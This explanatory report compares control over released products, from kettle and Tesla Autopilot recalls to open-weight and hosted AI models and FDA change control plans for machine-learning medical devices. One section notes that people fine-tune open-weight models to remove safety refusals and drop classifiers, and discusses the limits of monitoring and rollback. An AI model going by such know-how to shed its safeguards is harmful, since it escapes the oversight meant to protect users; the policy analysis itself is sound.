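# Human control over software that can be copied, updated and repurposed after release

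## What changes when a product can be copied, updated and repurposed

Control over released software is the power of a maker, an owner or a public authority to restrict, correct or withdraw a program after people have begun to use it. Makers of physical goods have long had procedures for this, chiefly the product recall. Those procedures rely on goods being hard to duplicate and staying as they were when they left the factory. Both assumptions are weaker for software, which can be copied and updated after release. They are weaker still for artificial intelligence (AI) models, because people can put one model to many uses that its developers never tested.

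### From kettles to AI models

An electric kettle is a static artefact, a product whose behaviour doesn't change after it leaves the maker, except through wear and damage. A factory has to build every copy. A kettle that passed its safety tests will boil water in a kitchen the way it did in the laboratory. If someone finds a fault later, the maker can address it only by getting the kettle back or persuading its owner to act.

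Persuading owners to stop using a faulty product is slow. In May 2026 the German firm Zwilling recalled about 113,440 kettles in the United States, where they had been on sale since 2019, because the handle could come off and spill the hot contents. Owners who want a refund must unplug the kettle, cut its cord and upload a photograph, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *ZWILLING J. A. Henckels Aktiengesellschaft Recalls Electric Water Kettles* (2026). When the seller of Sekaer travel kettles ignored requests for a recall, CPSC had to warn owners directly and urge them to throw the kettles away.

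Recalls also miss many units. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65 per cent for 865 recalls from fiscal years 2014 to 2016, including stock still held by manufacturers and shops. *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed* (2024), from the campaign group Kids In Danger, puts the successful share at only 22 per cent for recalled children's products already in consumers' hands. The correction rate may somewhat understate how many recalled units are out of use, because it counts only refunds, replacements and repairs. Owners of cheap goods may simply throw them away, as the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* points out.

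Anyone with the file for an ordinary program can copy it at almost no cost and without a factory, and the copy works as well as the original. Test results still apply to an installed program that nobody changes, because it keeps executing the instructions its maker tested, but makers now routinely send updates over the internet. These updates often improve control, because a maker connected to every copy can repair them all without collecting any. This is how Tesla could carry out a car recall as a software update. A program updated this way is an adaptive system, meaning software whose behaviour changes after release through its maker's updates, its users' changes or its own learning.

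Tests before release predict the later usefulness and risks of AI models even less reliably, because nobody writes out a model's behaviour by hand. Current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection. Each weight is a number. In training, an algorithm runs the network through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The resulting weights determine how the model responds, and developers learn what it does largely by trying it.

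Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model is a file that anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can use.

Anyone who has the model file can also change it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. Developers use it to adapt a model to radiological images, for instance, or to make it refuse dangerous requests. Measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests are called safeguards. Some, such as trained refusals, are part of the model's weights. Others are placed around the model, such as a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can undo the trained refusals by fine-tuning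 it again, and can leave out the classifier.

Much therefore depends on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change, as happened with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Some cases fall in between, because some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the interface, and some publish weights under a restrictive licence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) nonetheless places the critical boundary where the weights become public. That seems right, because copies can then spread and change without the developer seeing any of it.

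Hosting a model does not fully protect it. Thieves could take the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case up to December 2025. Competitors can also reproduce part of a hosted model's ability without access to its weights by training a "student" model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Even so, the provider of a hosted model has far more control over it than Zwilling has over a kettle it has sold. The developer of an open-weight model has less control than Zwilling, which at least knows how many kettles it made.

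### Where the changes come from

When a provider updates a hosted model, it changes for all users at once. The provider may fine-tune the model again, connect it to a database of recent facts, or change only a filter, and these updates can look the same from the outside.

Users' modifications affect their own copies and any they pass on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what downloaders can do: fine-tune the model for another purpose, merge it with other models, strip out its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or build it into an agent, a program that pursues a goal with tools such as a web browser. They can do all this without the developer's help or even knowledge. Users can also make a model harmful without meaning to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence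 that harmless-looking fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe when released. It also reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

Changes that come from the system's own learning or memory are harder to spot. Most models do not learn in use, and their weights stay frozen. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from a firm called The Memory Company, describes how researchers gave two frozen models an external memory. They turned the feedback from each completed task into plain-language rules and stored them there for later tasks. Success rates rose as the memory filled. The firm presumably has a commercial interest in the result, but whatever the size of the gain, an inspector who compared the weights before and after would find no difference even though the agent was acting differently.

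All of these changes reduce the value of earlier tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) observes that between release and retirement, a model gathers benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals, all of which apply to one exact set of numbers. If the numbers change, the approvals describe a model that is no longer running. An agent with a growing memory can also change beyond what was approved, even if its numbers stay the same.

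### Means of control, and what each requires

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to judge from tests what it will do in conditions that nobody has tried. The developer can correct a wrong decision about a hosted model but cannot undo the publication of weights. Some developers give themselves more time by releasing in stages, to progressively larger groups.

A host can restrict access to a system only if users must go through the host to reach it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) says such a host can block particular users, cap the number of outputs per hour, remove features, prohibit certain uses and, as a last resort, shut the model down. The paper excludes open models because these restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. Restrictions also create problems for hosts because customers come to depend on a model, so the paper advises developers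 to arrange fallback systems beforehand and to write the right to restrict access into their contracts. The worldwide withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 tested this kind of dependence.

A developer can update every copy of a product only if it can reach each one and the owners accept the change or cannot refuse it. A company that hosts the software itself only has to change its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

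Rolling back means returning a deployed system to an earlier version. The maker needs the same channel and must have kept an earlier version that still works with whatever customers have since connected to the system. OpenAI was able to roll back GPT-4o in 2025. Casper and colleagues contrast that reversal with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company had no way to take back and which had over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

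A recall withdraws or corrects copies that are already in use. The maker must know where the copies are and get their holders to act. Hosting sites can delete a model from their pages, which deters many casual users but does not stop anyone who saved the file or finds it elsewhere. It is also hard to prove that a software recall has worked. A photograph of a cut cord is enough to show that one kettle is out of use, but deleting a file does not show whether other copies remain.

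Limiting use by contract or law works only if somebody notices a breach, can identify who committed it and has the legal means to act. Many model licences contain behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) compares these clauses across popular licences and includes the policies for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models. But Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects and found that 35.5 per cent of the transitions from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) accordingly advises rights holders to back a licence with a separate contract or gated access. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts should enforce many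 of these terms, because they discourage good-faith research and restrict competition. They concede that developers would then have fewer tools against misuse, and would prefer statutes to define the forbidden uses.

Statutes can also impose duties on manufacturers. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products treats software as a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains, in its summary of the proposal, that a lack of updates can count as a defect if providing them was within the manufacturer's control. Under such a rule, a manufacturer that can update every copy also has a duty to provide updates. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

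A provider can monitor use of a model it hosts because every request passes through its servers. Use of downloaded weights passes through no such point, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists indirect substitutes: identifying marks in the model or its output, checks on altered versions that people post publicly, and inference from abuse of similar hosted systems. These can reveal kinds of misuse, but not what a given copy is doing. Most other means of control depend on monitoring in practice, because a provider that cannot see a problem won't know it needs to block, update or roll back anything.

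### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Most of these requirements are much easier to meet if the developer keeps the file. Shevlane (2022) makes a general argument on this point in *Structured Access*, observing that software is both information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does things when it runs. A developer can hand over the information, or let people use the tool while keeping the file. The second approach, structured access, lets people use a model without giving them the means to copy or alter it.

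Shevlane argues that developers cannot prevent misuse by sharing only the harmless part of their know-how, because anyone who knows enough to use a model well also knows enough to misuse it. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, while those without it could produce no text at all. Developers also cannot take information back once they have shared it, and recipients can pass it on to others.

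Structured access therefore combines rules on use (who may use the model, and for what) with barriers against modification and reproduction, because users could otherwise remove the rules. Developers can try to do this on a user's own device, for instance by encrypting the weights or by making them so sensitive that fine-tuning ruins the model. Shevlane considers this difficult and worth attempting mainly where a constant connection is impossible, as in self-driving cars.

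Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the servers. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He also argues that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it, and that those who already have money and authority may gain most from unrestricted tools. This is a good answer to the claim that publication makes AI democratic, but it is less helpful to a user who wants a system that keeps working. Someone with a private copy keeps the model and the data on their own hardware when a provider changes or closes its product. Under structured access, that person has to rely on the host, or on outside rules that Shevlane could only propose.

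### Control and oversight

A provider that holds the file has the opportunity to supervise a system but may not use it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that laws and standards use "control" and "oversight" loosely, and they distinguish the two. Control is meant to prevent failures and takes place before or during operation. For example, engineers build limits into a car's fuel injection beforehand because it runs too fast for any person to watch. Oversight takes place afterwards, as a review of events, or at the level of policy. A bank exercises oversight when it discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it in time. For software in use, control is the ability to change or stop what a system does while it operates, and oversight is watching and reviewing what it does, with or without the power to step in at that moment.

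A provider can have oversight of a model without control over it, or the reverse. Staff who read last week's conversations may learn a great deal about a model and still be unable to interrupt a harmful conversation today. Oversight also fails if reviewers don't understand the system well enough to recognise a fault, and their understanding becomes outdated when the system changes or is put to a new use. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take the wheel. The plan fails if the car carries only children, even though the software is the same. For open-weight chatbots, they accept that developers will generally have no oversight of what others deploy, provided that the developers can justify the release, for example by showing that foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits.

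Four questions bring these differences out in any particular case.

- **Who can reach the copies?** It may be the maker, each owner separately, or nobody.
- **Who decides on a change?** A provider can impose an update that its customers did not want, and a downloader can make one that the developer would have refused.
- **Who can tell that a change has happened?** A kettle with a cut cord is plain to see. A hosted model with new weights may look to its users exactly as it did the day before.
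- **Can anyone undo it?** A host can restore the old version if it kept one. No one can do that for every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and restoring a version does not reverse what the system did in the meantime.

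## A recall by software update: Tesla's Autopilot, 2023 onwards

Cars fall between the kettle and the hosted model because they are physical goods with registered owners, but makers can now correct some of their faults over a mobile connection. Other faults still have to be fixed in a garage. The American electric carmaker Tesla has run recalls of both kinds. Its dispute with the US regulator over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, has produced a long public record.

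### The recall at a garage

An American car recall starts when the maker determines that its cars have a safety defect, either on its own or under pressure from the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The maker then files a report describing the affected cars, the defect and the free repair, finds the current owners through state registration records, and writes to them. In a letter to Tesla about a faulty rear-view camera display, NHTSA (2024) required a draft of the owners' letter at least five days before mailing. Once notified, the owner has to book an appointment and bring the car in.

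Many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair. Tesla recalled 487 cars because an air bag might tear as it inflated, which software cannot fix. It began notifying owners in February 2025 and had dealt with 122 cars by the end of the first reporting quarter. After six quarters the total was 365, or 75 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026). Tesla listed none of the owners as unreachable, so undelivered letters do not explain the gap. This is one small recall, not a national average, but it shows that repairs can be slow even when the maker can reach the owners.

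### A driver who has to watch

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they form a Level 2 system on the scale of the engineering body SAE, meaning the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises constantly and remains responsible. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Tesla has repeatedly said Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and requires an attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

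In August 2021, NHTSA opened an inquiry into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and set aside 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three types. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. In 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer.

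The 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people, give a rough measure of how well drivers were supervising. For 109 of them, investigators had enough video and vehicle data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) puts that time at five seconds or more in 59 crashes, including at least ten seconds in 19, and at less than two seconds in only eight. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 140 metres in five seconds. Investigators could also reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 per cent of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78 per cent.

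These figures cover only crashes and leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time, so they cannot be used to estimate how often supervision fails. NHTSA also did not compare them with figures for a matched group of Tesla drivers who were steering for themselves, some of whom presumably also brake too late. Still, in over half of the timed crashes the driver had several seconds to act. That is enough to conclude that relying on the driver to intervene is a poor safety plan unless something keeps the driver attentive.

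Tesla's monitoring was supposed to do that, but the drivers in these crashes had satisfied its attention checks. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with loose limits on where and how people could use the system. The steering made this worse. In the rival systems that NHTSA tested, lane-keeping paused when the driver corrected the steering, then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver's correction, and Autosteer switched off if the driver persisted, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all. Cruise control could stay on after Autosteer switched off, so a driver who had nudged the wheel might not realise that nobody was steering. In 43 of the 55 accidental-override crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the override.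 The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

### Two million cars without an appointment

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in a series of meetings from October 2023, and Tesla decided on 5 December to conduct a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed a week later, covers 2,031,220 cars built since 2012 and estimates that 100 per cent of them have the defect. A faulty batch of parts may affect only some units of a product, but a software fault is present in every car with the same program. Tesla wrote that it disagreed with the agency's analysis but was acting to resolve the investigation. It conceded only that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances.

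The recall followed a different order from one carried out in a garage. New cars left the factory with the corrected software from midday on 7 December, before Tesla filed the recall. The first cars already on the road were due to receive it on or shortly after 12 December. Tesla planned to notify owners on 10 February 2024, by which time it could already have updated many of their cars. Tesla did not need NHTSA to approve the new version first, whereas makers of some medical devices agree later changes with their regulator in advance.

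NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts to the remedy:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, an accidental override switches off the cruise control as well as Autosteer, and the car slows noticeably.
- Away from motorways, the system became stricter about attention as the car approached traffic lights and other controls.
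- It also monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers whom the system had forced out of Autopilot three or five times, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera, lost it for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings became larger and moved closer to the driver's line of sight.

The one-week suspension lets Tesla withdraw one function from one driver and restore it later without touching the car, which no garage repair can do.

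The update spread quickly by the standards of recalls. According to figures for the first quarter of 2024, Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 cars, or 90 per cent, whereas the air-bag recall had reached 25 per cent after its first quarter. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives a total of 2,007,492 at the end of 2025, or 98.8 per cent. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Tesla had planned from the start to send the update to some cars later than others. The remaining 23,728 cars still did not have the update, whereas the provider of a hosted model can update it for every user.

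### Did the remedy work?

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation because Tesla had recalled the cars, and the same day it opened a recall query (RQ24-009) into whether the recall had been adequate. Its preliminary analysis had found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. They were of the same three types as before: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

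The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not end the problem, but they are weak evidence that it made no difference. NHTSA's earlier review had counted 216 crashes of these types in about a year up to August 2023, so 20 in four and a half months might be an improvement. The low count could equally reflect late reports, a preliminary tally, or many cars having only recently received the update. To tell these explanations apart, one needs to know how far people drove on Autopilot with and without the remedy, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those distances week by week.

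Even Tesla's crash data have gaps. A car can report a crash over the mobile network only if it has a signal and an undamaged antenna, and Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an air bag or another safety device triggered by an explosive charge. Air bags deploy in about 18 per cent of the crashes that US police report. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not reported to Tesla. A maker that can update two million cars remotely can therefore still miss many of the crashes it would need to know about to judge whether the update had helped.

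NHTSA's own test is more informative than the crash count. Engineers at its research centre covered the cabin camera, compared cars before and after the update, and found no difference in when the driver warnings began. This result matters most for cars that have no cabin camera or whose camera cannot see the driver. The test did not measure how much the remedy helped in cars whose camera has a clear view.

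The agency also doubted that the remedy would last. On cars already on the road, single-pull activation was off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of the extra checks that follow activation. It had also sent out other updates, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, to address problems that NHTSA had raised before the recall. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left these out of the recall. Any maker can keep changing a software remedy, unlike a replacement air bag, and in this case the driver could change it too. If makers can also correct safety faults through routine updates, outside any recall, the regulator may lose its formal record of what was wrong.

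Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to get away with the least possible remedy. The optional setting and the camera test are consistent with his view, but he was commenting on NHTSA's questions before Tesla had answered them.

Tesla sent its first answers on 1 July 2024 and asked NHTSA to keep all of them confidential. No public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). The following month, NHTSA (2024) gave the company until 4 September to send attachments about the updates it had left out of the recall. NHTSA appears not to have published a finding on the remedy by late 2026. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) lists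 five open federal investigations into Tesla and omits the recall query, but does not report that NHTSA closed it. Meanwhile, in March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance software, in about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

### Recording which version a car runs

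NHTSA had to ask Tesla for, among other things, each car's software version and the dates when Tesla sent the remedy and the car installed it. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires carmakers to keep much of this information routinely. It applies in the European Union, Britain, Japan and elsewhere, but not in the United States.

Under the regulation, a maker needs a certified system for managing software updates before it can get a new type of car approved. It must be able to identify every version, original or updated, of the software in the vehicle systems that the approval covers. Each of those vehicle systems can carry an identification number, called an RXSWIN, which an inspector can read through a standard port on the car. If an update changes something that matters to the approval, the maker must go back to the authority, and the number changes. Before sending any update,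 the maker must list the cars it is meant for and confirm that it is compatible with their last known configuration.

These records would help an authority establish which cars had received Tesla's remedy and whether Tesla had later replaced it. They would not show whether drivers had turned single-pull activation back off or were watching the road.

### Faults that updates did and did not cure

Other recalls show that a remote remedy can work. Some Teslas lost power steering because excess voltage overstressed components on a circuit board, and Tesla sent an update to prevent it. NHTSA found that complaints fell after the update and closed its analysis, according to The EV Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla power steering investigation*. That fault was entirely in the car, whereas the Autopilot remedy consisted largely of warnings and penalties, so its success depends on how two million drivers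 respond to them.

Even without a driver, it can be hard to tell whether an update has fixed a fault. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, found that its cars could pass a stopped school bus while the bus's red lights were flashing. It owns its fleet and had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the recall. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. As with Autopilot, a count of incidents without the distance driven cannot show whether the cars got better or worse. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo said that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, the improvement came only some months after the update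 that Waymo had reported as the completed remedy.

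## Medical devices approved together with their future changes

Unlike Tesla, makers of medical devices in the United States can agree with their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on later changes to a device before they sell it. They also agree on the tests that each change has to pass.

### A device authorised in one form

The FDA authorises a device in the form that the maker submits. If the maker later wants to make a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, the maker generally has to file again. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* gives the two usual routes. One is a supplement to a premarket approval, the process for high-risk devices. The other is a new 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

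This arrangement suits a device that its maker doesn't expect to change, but it makes it harder to improve software that could get better with new data. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) gives the example of a blood test from Sight Diagnostics. The device photographs a blood sample, and an algorithm estimates the blood count. The FDA requires the company to lock the whole procedure, from taking the blood to running the algorithm, before it can sell the test. The company might later want to train a more complex model or use a different imaging device. Either change could make the test more accurate, but neither is certain to, so the FDA has a reason to check.

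A locked algorithm gives the same answer to the same input until the maker releases a new version. A continuously learning algorithm changes during use because the software retrains the model on new data and deploys it without a person approving each step. Many arrangements fall in between, such as a model that the maker retrains once a year. *AEGIS* reports that makers generally lock the algorithms they sell, and counts over 1,500 machine-learning devices with FDA authorisation by June 2026.

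A locked algorithm can become less accurate even though it does not change. Hospitals buy new scanners, doctors change how they treat a disease, and the mix of patients shifts, so a model trained on older data can make more mistakes. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture this decline because a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as a reportable event.

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found that few makers had retrained their devices. Among two-year-old devices, about 20 per cent had received an update of any kind and about 1.4 per cent had received a retrained model. The cost of a new submission may not have been the reason, since some makers may have had no new data or no evidence that their model was getting worse. But *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes the same pattern in Europe and attributes it to the paperwork and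 cost of a new assessment.

### What goes into a change control plan

The maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker wants to make later and how it will test each one. FDA reviews the device and the plan together, and if it authorises both, the maker can make the changes in the plan without filing again. FDA proposed this approach in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

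FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The edition reissued in August 2025 recommends the same three. Although the guidance is not binding, a maker that departs from an authorised plan will generally have a device that is legally "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seek to have it seized.

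The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the reason for each. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It gives three kinds that may be suitable: retraining to improve performance, accepting data from new equipment, and adapting the device to a particular group of patients within the population it already serves. The maker must also state whether software or a person will carry out each change, how often changes will happen, and whether every device will receive the same changes. For instance, a hospital's copy might adapt to that hospital's patients. FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, but suggests that makers set limits on how much the software can change.

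The modification protocol describes in four parts how the maker will carry out each change. In the first part, which covers data, the maker explains where new data will come from, whether they represent the patients who will use the device, and how it will establish the right answer for each case. The maker also has to keep the test data away from the people developing the model. Otherwise they could tune the model to the test, and a good score would be weak evidence of how well the model works on new patients.

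The maker specifies which parts of the model retraining may change and what will trigger it, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured decline in performance. It also sets the measures, statistical methods and pass marks for the performance tests in advance. The tests have to cover features that the change might affect by accident as well as those it is meant to improve. The update procedure covers how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them, and how the maker will watch for problems afterwards. FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria for rolling back an update.

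In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of every planned change and explains how the tests in the protocol address the risks. One such risk is that a retrained model will work less well for some groups of patients.

FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original guards against "bio-creep", a gradual decline through a series of individually acceptable changes. If a test allowed each version to be up to two percentage points less accurate than its predecessor, then after five updates the device could be ten points less accurate than the one FDA authorised and still have passed every test. Congress set a similar rule for makers who seek clearance for a new product by comparing it with an existing device: they must use the version FDA authorised, not one that has since changed under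 a plan.

### What falls outside it, and what users learn

A plan cannot cover a change to what a device is for. FDA gives the example of software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Its maker could retrain it to find more of the misplaced tubes, or make it work with more X-ray machines, if the plan includes those changes. If the maker also trained the software to detect a collapsed lung, it would need a new submission, even if the new function was just as accurate.

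The same applies to a change of user. The maker of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions could extend it to other smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard. A version that patients use themselves would need a new submission, because the plan did not cover the risks of advising someone with no medical training.

A maker may also have to file a new submission if it doesn't test a permitted change the way the plan specifies. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the company cannot use the method it promised for establishing the right answers and substitutes another, so it has to file again. This makes sense because FDA authorised the change only on condition that a particular test would support it. Changes to the plan itself usually need a new submission too.

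FDA recommends that makers state in the labelling that a device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how it is used. When a maker carries out a change, it should update the labelling to describe the change, the device's current performance and the evidence behind it. The labelling should describe the version the user has, including any adaptation to a particular site. Public summaries should also list the planned changes and the tests, although makers can leave out trade secrets. FDA can legally require some of this information, but most of its detailed advice is only a recommendation.

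### Fewer false alarms: an example from the guidance

One FDA example is software for intensive care that reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a monitor. It sounds an alarm when it detects patterns that appear as a patient starts to become unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, but the retrained model could do this by sounding the alarm less often and missing patients who need help. The plan therefore requires a significant fall in false alarms and allows only a small drop in the share of real episodes the device detects (its sensitivity).

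FDA's example uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures here are invented. The original device detects 90 per cent of real episodes, and the plan sets the lowest acceptable figure at 88 per cent. In the test, the retrained model detects 89.5 per cent. If the test included 1,000 episodes, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 87.6 to 91.4 per cent. The true figure could be below 88, so the model fails. With 4,000 episodes and the same result, the interval narrows to about 88.5 to 90.5 per cent, and the model passes if false alarms have also fallen enough. The size of the test can decide the outcome, which is a good reason to fix it beforehand. FDA asks makers how they will do so.

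If the model passes, the maker updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without another submission. In FDA's variation on this example, the retrained model is no better at its original task but can predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the maker needs a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

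If a model fails its test, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) points out that FDA's final guidance applies this rule only to an "unresolvable" failure. If the maker investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, it can run the test again. This is reasonable when, say, someone loaded the wrong files. It would also let a maker explain away a bad result and retest until it got a good one. FDA asks what will stop developers from learning about the test data through repeated use, but the answer depends on the maker's own procedures.

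### How many devices have a plan

Most machine learning-enabled devices still have no plan for future changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. Radiology accounted for 15 of the 28, neurology for four and anaesthesiology for three. These specialties give only a rough idea of what changes the plans cover.

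Fibresolve is software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, without surgery. Its maker retrained the model under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The maker did not use any patient's data for both training and testing, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

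The count for 2024 was early because FDA did not finalise its guidance until that December. But use still seems to be low. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined it again in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they concluded most makers of AI devices are missing an opportunity to improve their products.

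One likely reason is that a plan can include only changes the maker foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes this as a serious limit for innovative devices, whose makers often cannot say at submission what they will want to change. The European Union's AI Act similarly allows planned changes, so the same limit applies there. A plan works best for routine improvements to a product that its maker already understands well.

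### Changes that are safe only one at a time

Even when a maker foresees every change, testing each one separately could miss their combined effect. For example, retraining the feeding-tube software might make it more accurate on images from the X-ray machines it already supports, and the original model might work equally well on images from new machines. The retrained model could still fail on the new machines if it has learnt to rely on some detail of the images that those machines record differently.

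The FDA requires the maker to test the whole device after each individual change and to test the planned changes in combination, where these tests apply. In the impact assessment, the maker should discuss how one change affects another and what all of them do together.

This deals with the objection in principle, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A plan with five optional changes allows 32 versions of the device, including the original. The maker doesn't need to test all 32 if it tests each version it intends to release. That is manageable when every customer receives the same update, but much harder when the software adapts separately at hundreds of hospitals, because each may end up with a unique version. The impact assessment is less help here, since the maker writes it before the changed models exist and can only predict how they will interact.

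The tests also depend on a sound method of scoring the new version. Scoring is harder for devices that write text, because a clinical question may have many acceptable answers. Some developers use a second language model as a judge to score the answers, and may also use its scores to choose between possible updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no standards for validating such a judge. It proposes that makers should also document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selects. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, FDA suggests that makers could rerun the benchmarks on modified devices, and asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another.

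### When the device answers differently

An update can pass all of these tests and still cause trouble for the people who use the device. Over months of work, a clinician learns when to trust the device and which of its warnings to ignore, and an update can make this knowledge out of date.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines a problem that Hatherley named a year earlier. Update opacity occurs when an expert user cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different answer to the same input than the previous version did. Suppose the software classifies a scan as normal in March but, after an update, classifies it as suspicious in April. The radiologist may not know whether the new version has found something real or has a new weakness. An explanation of only the April result would not settle this, because the radiologist needs to know what has changed.

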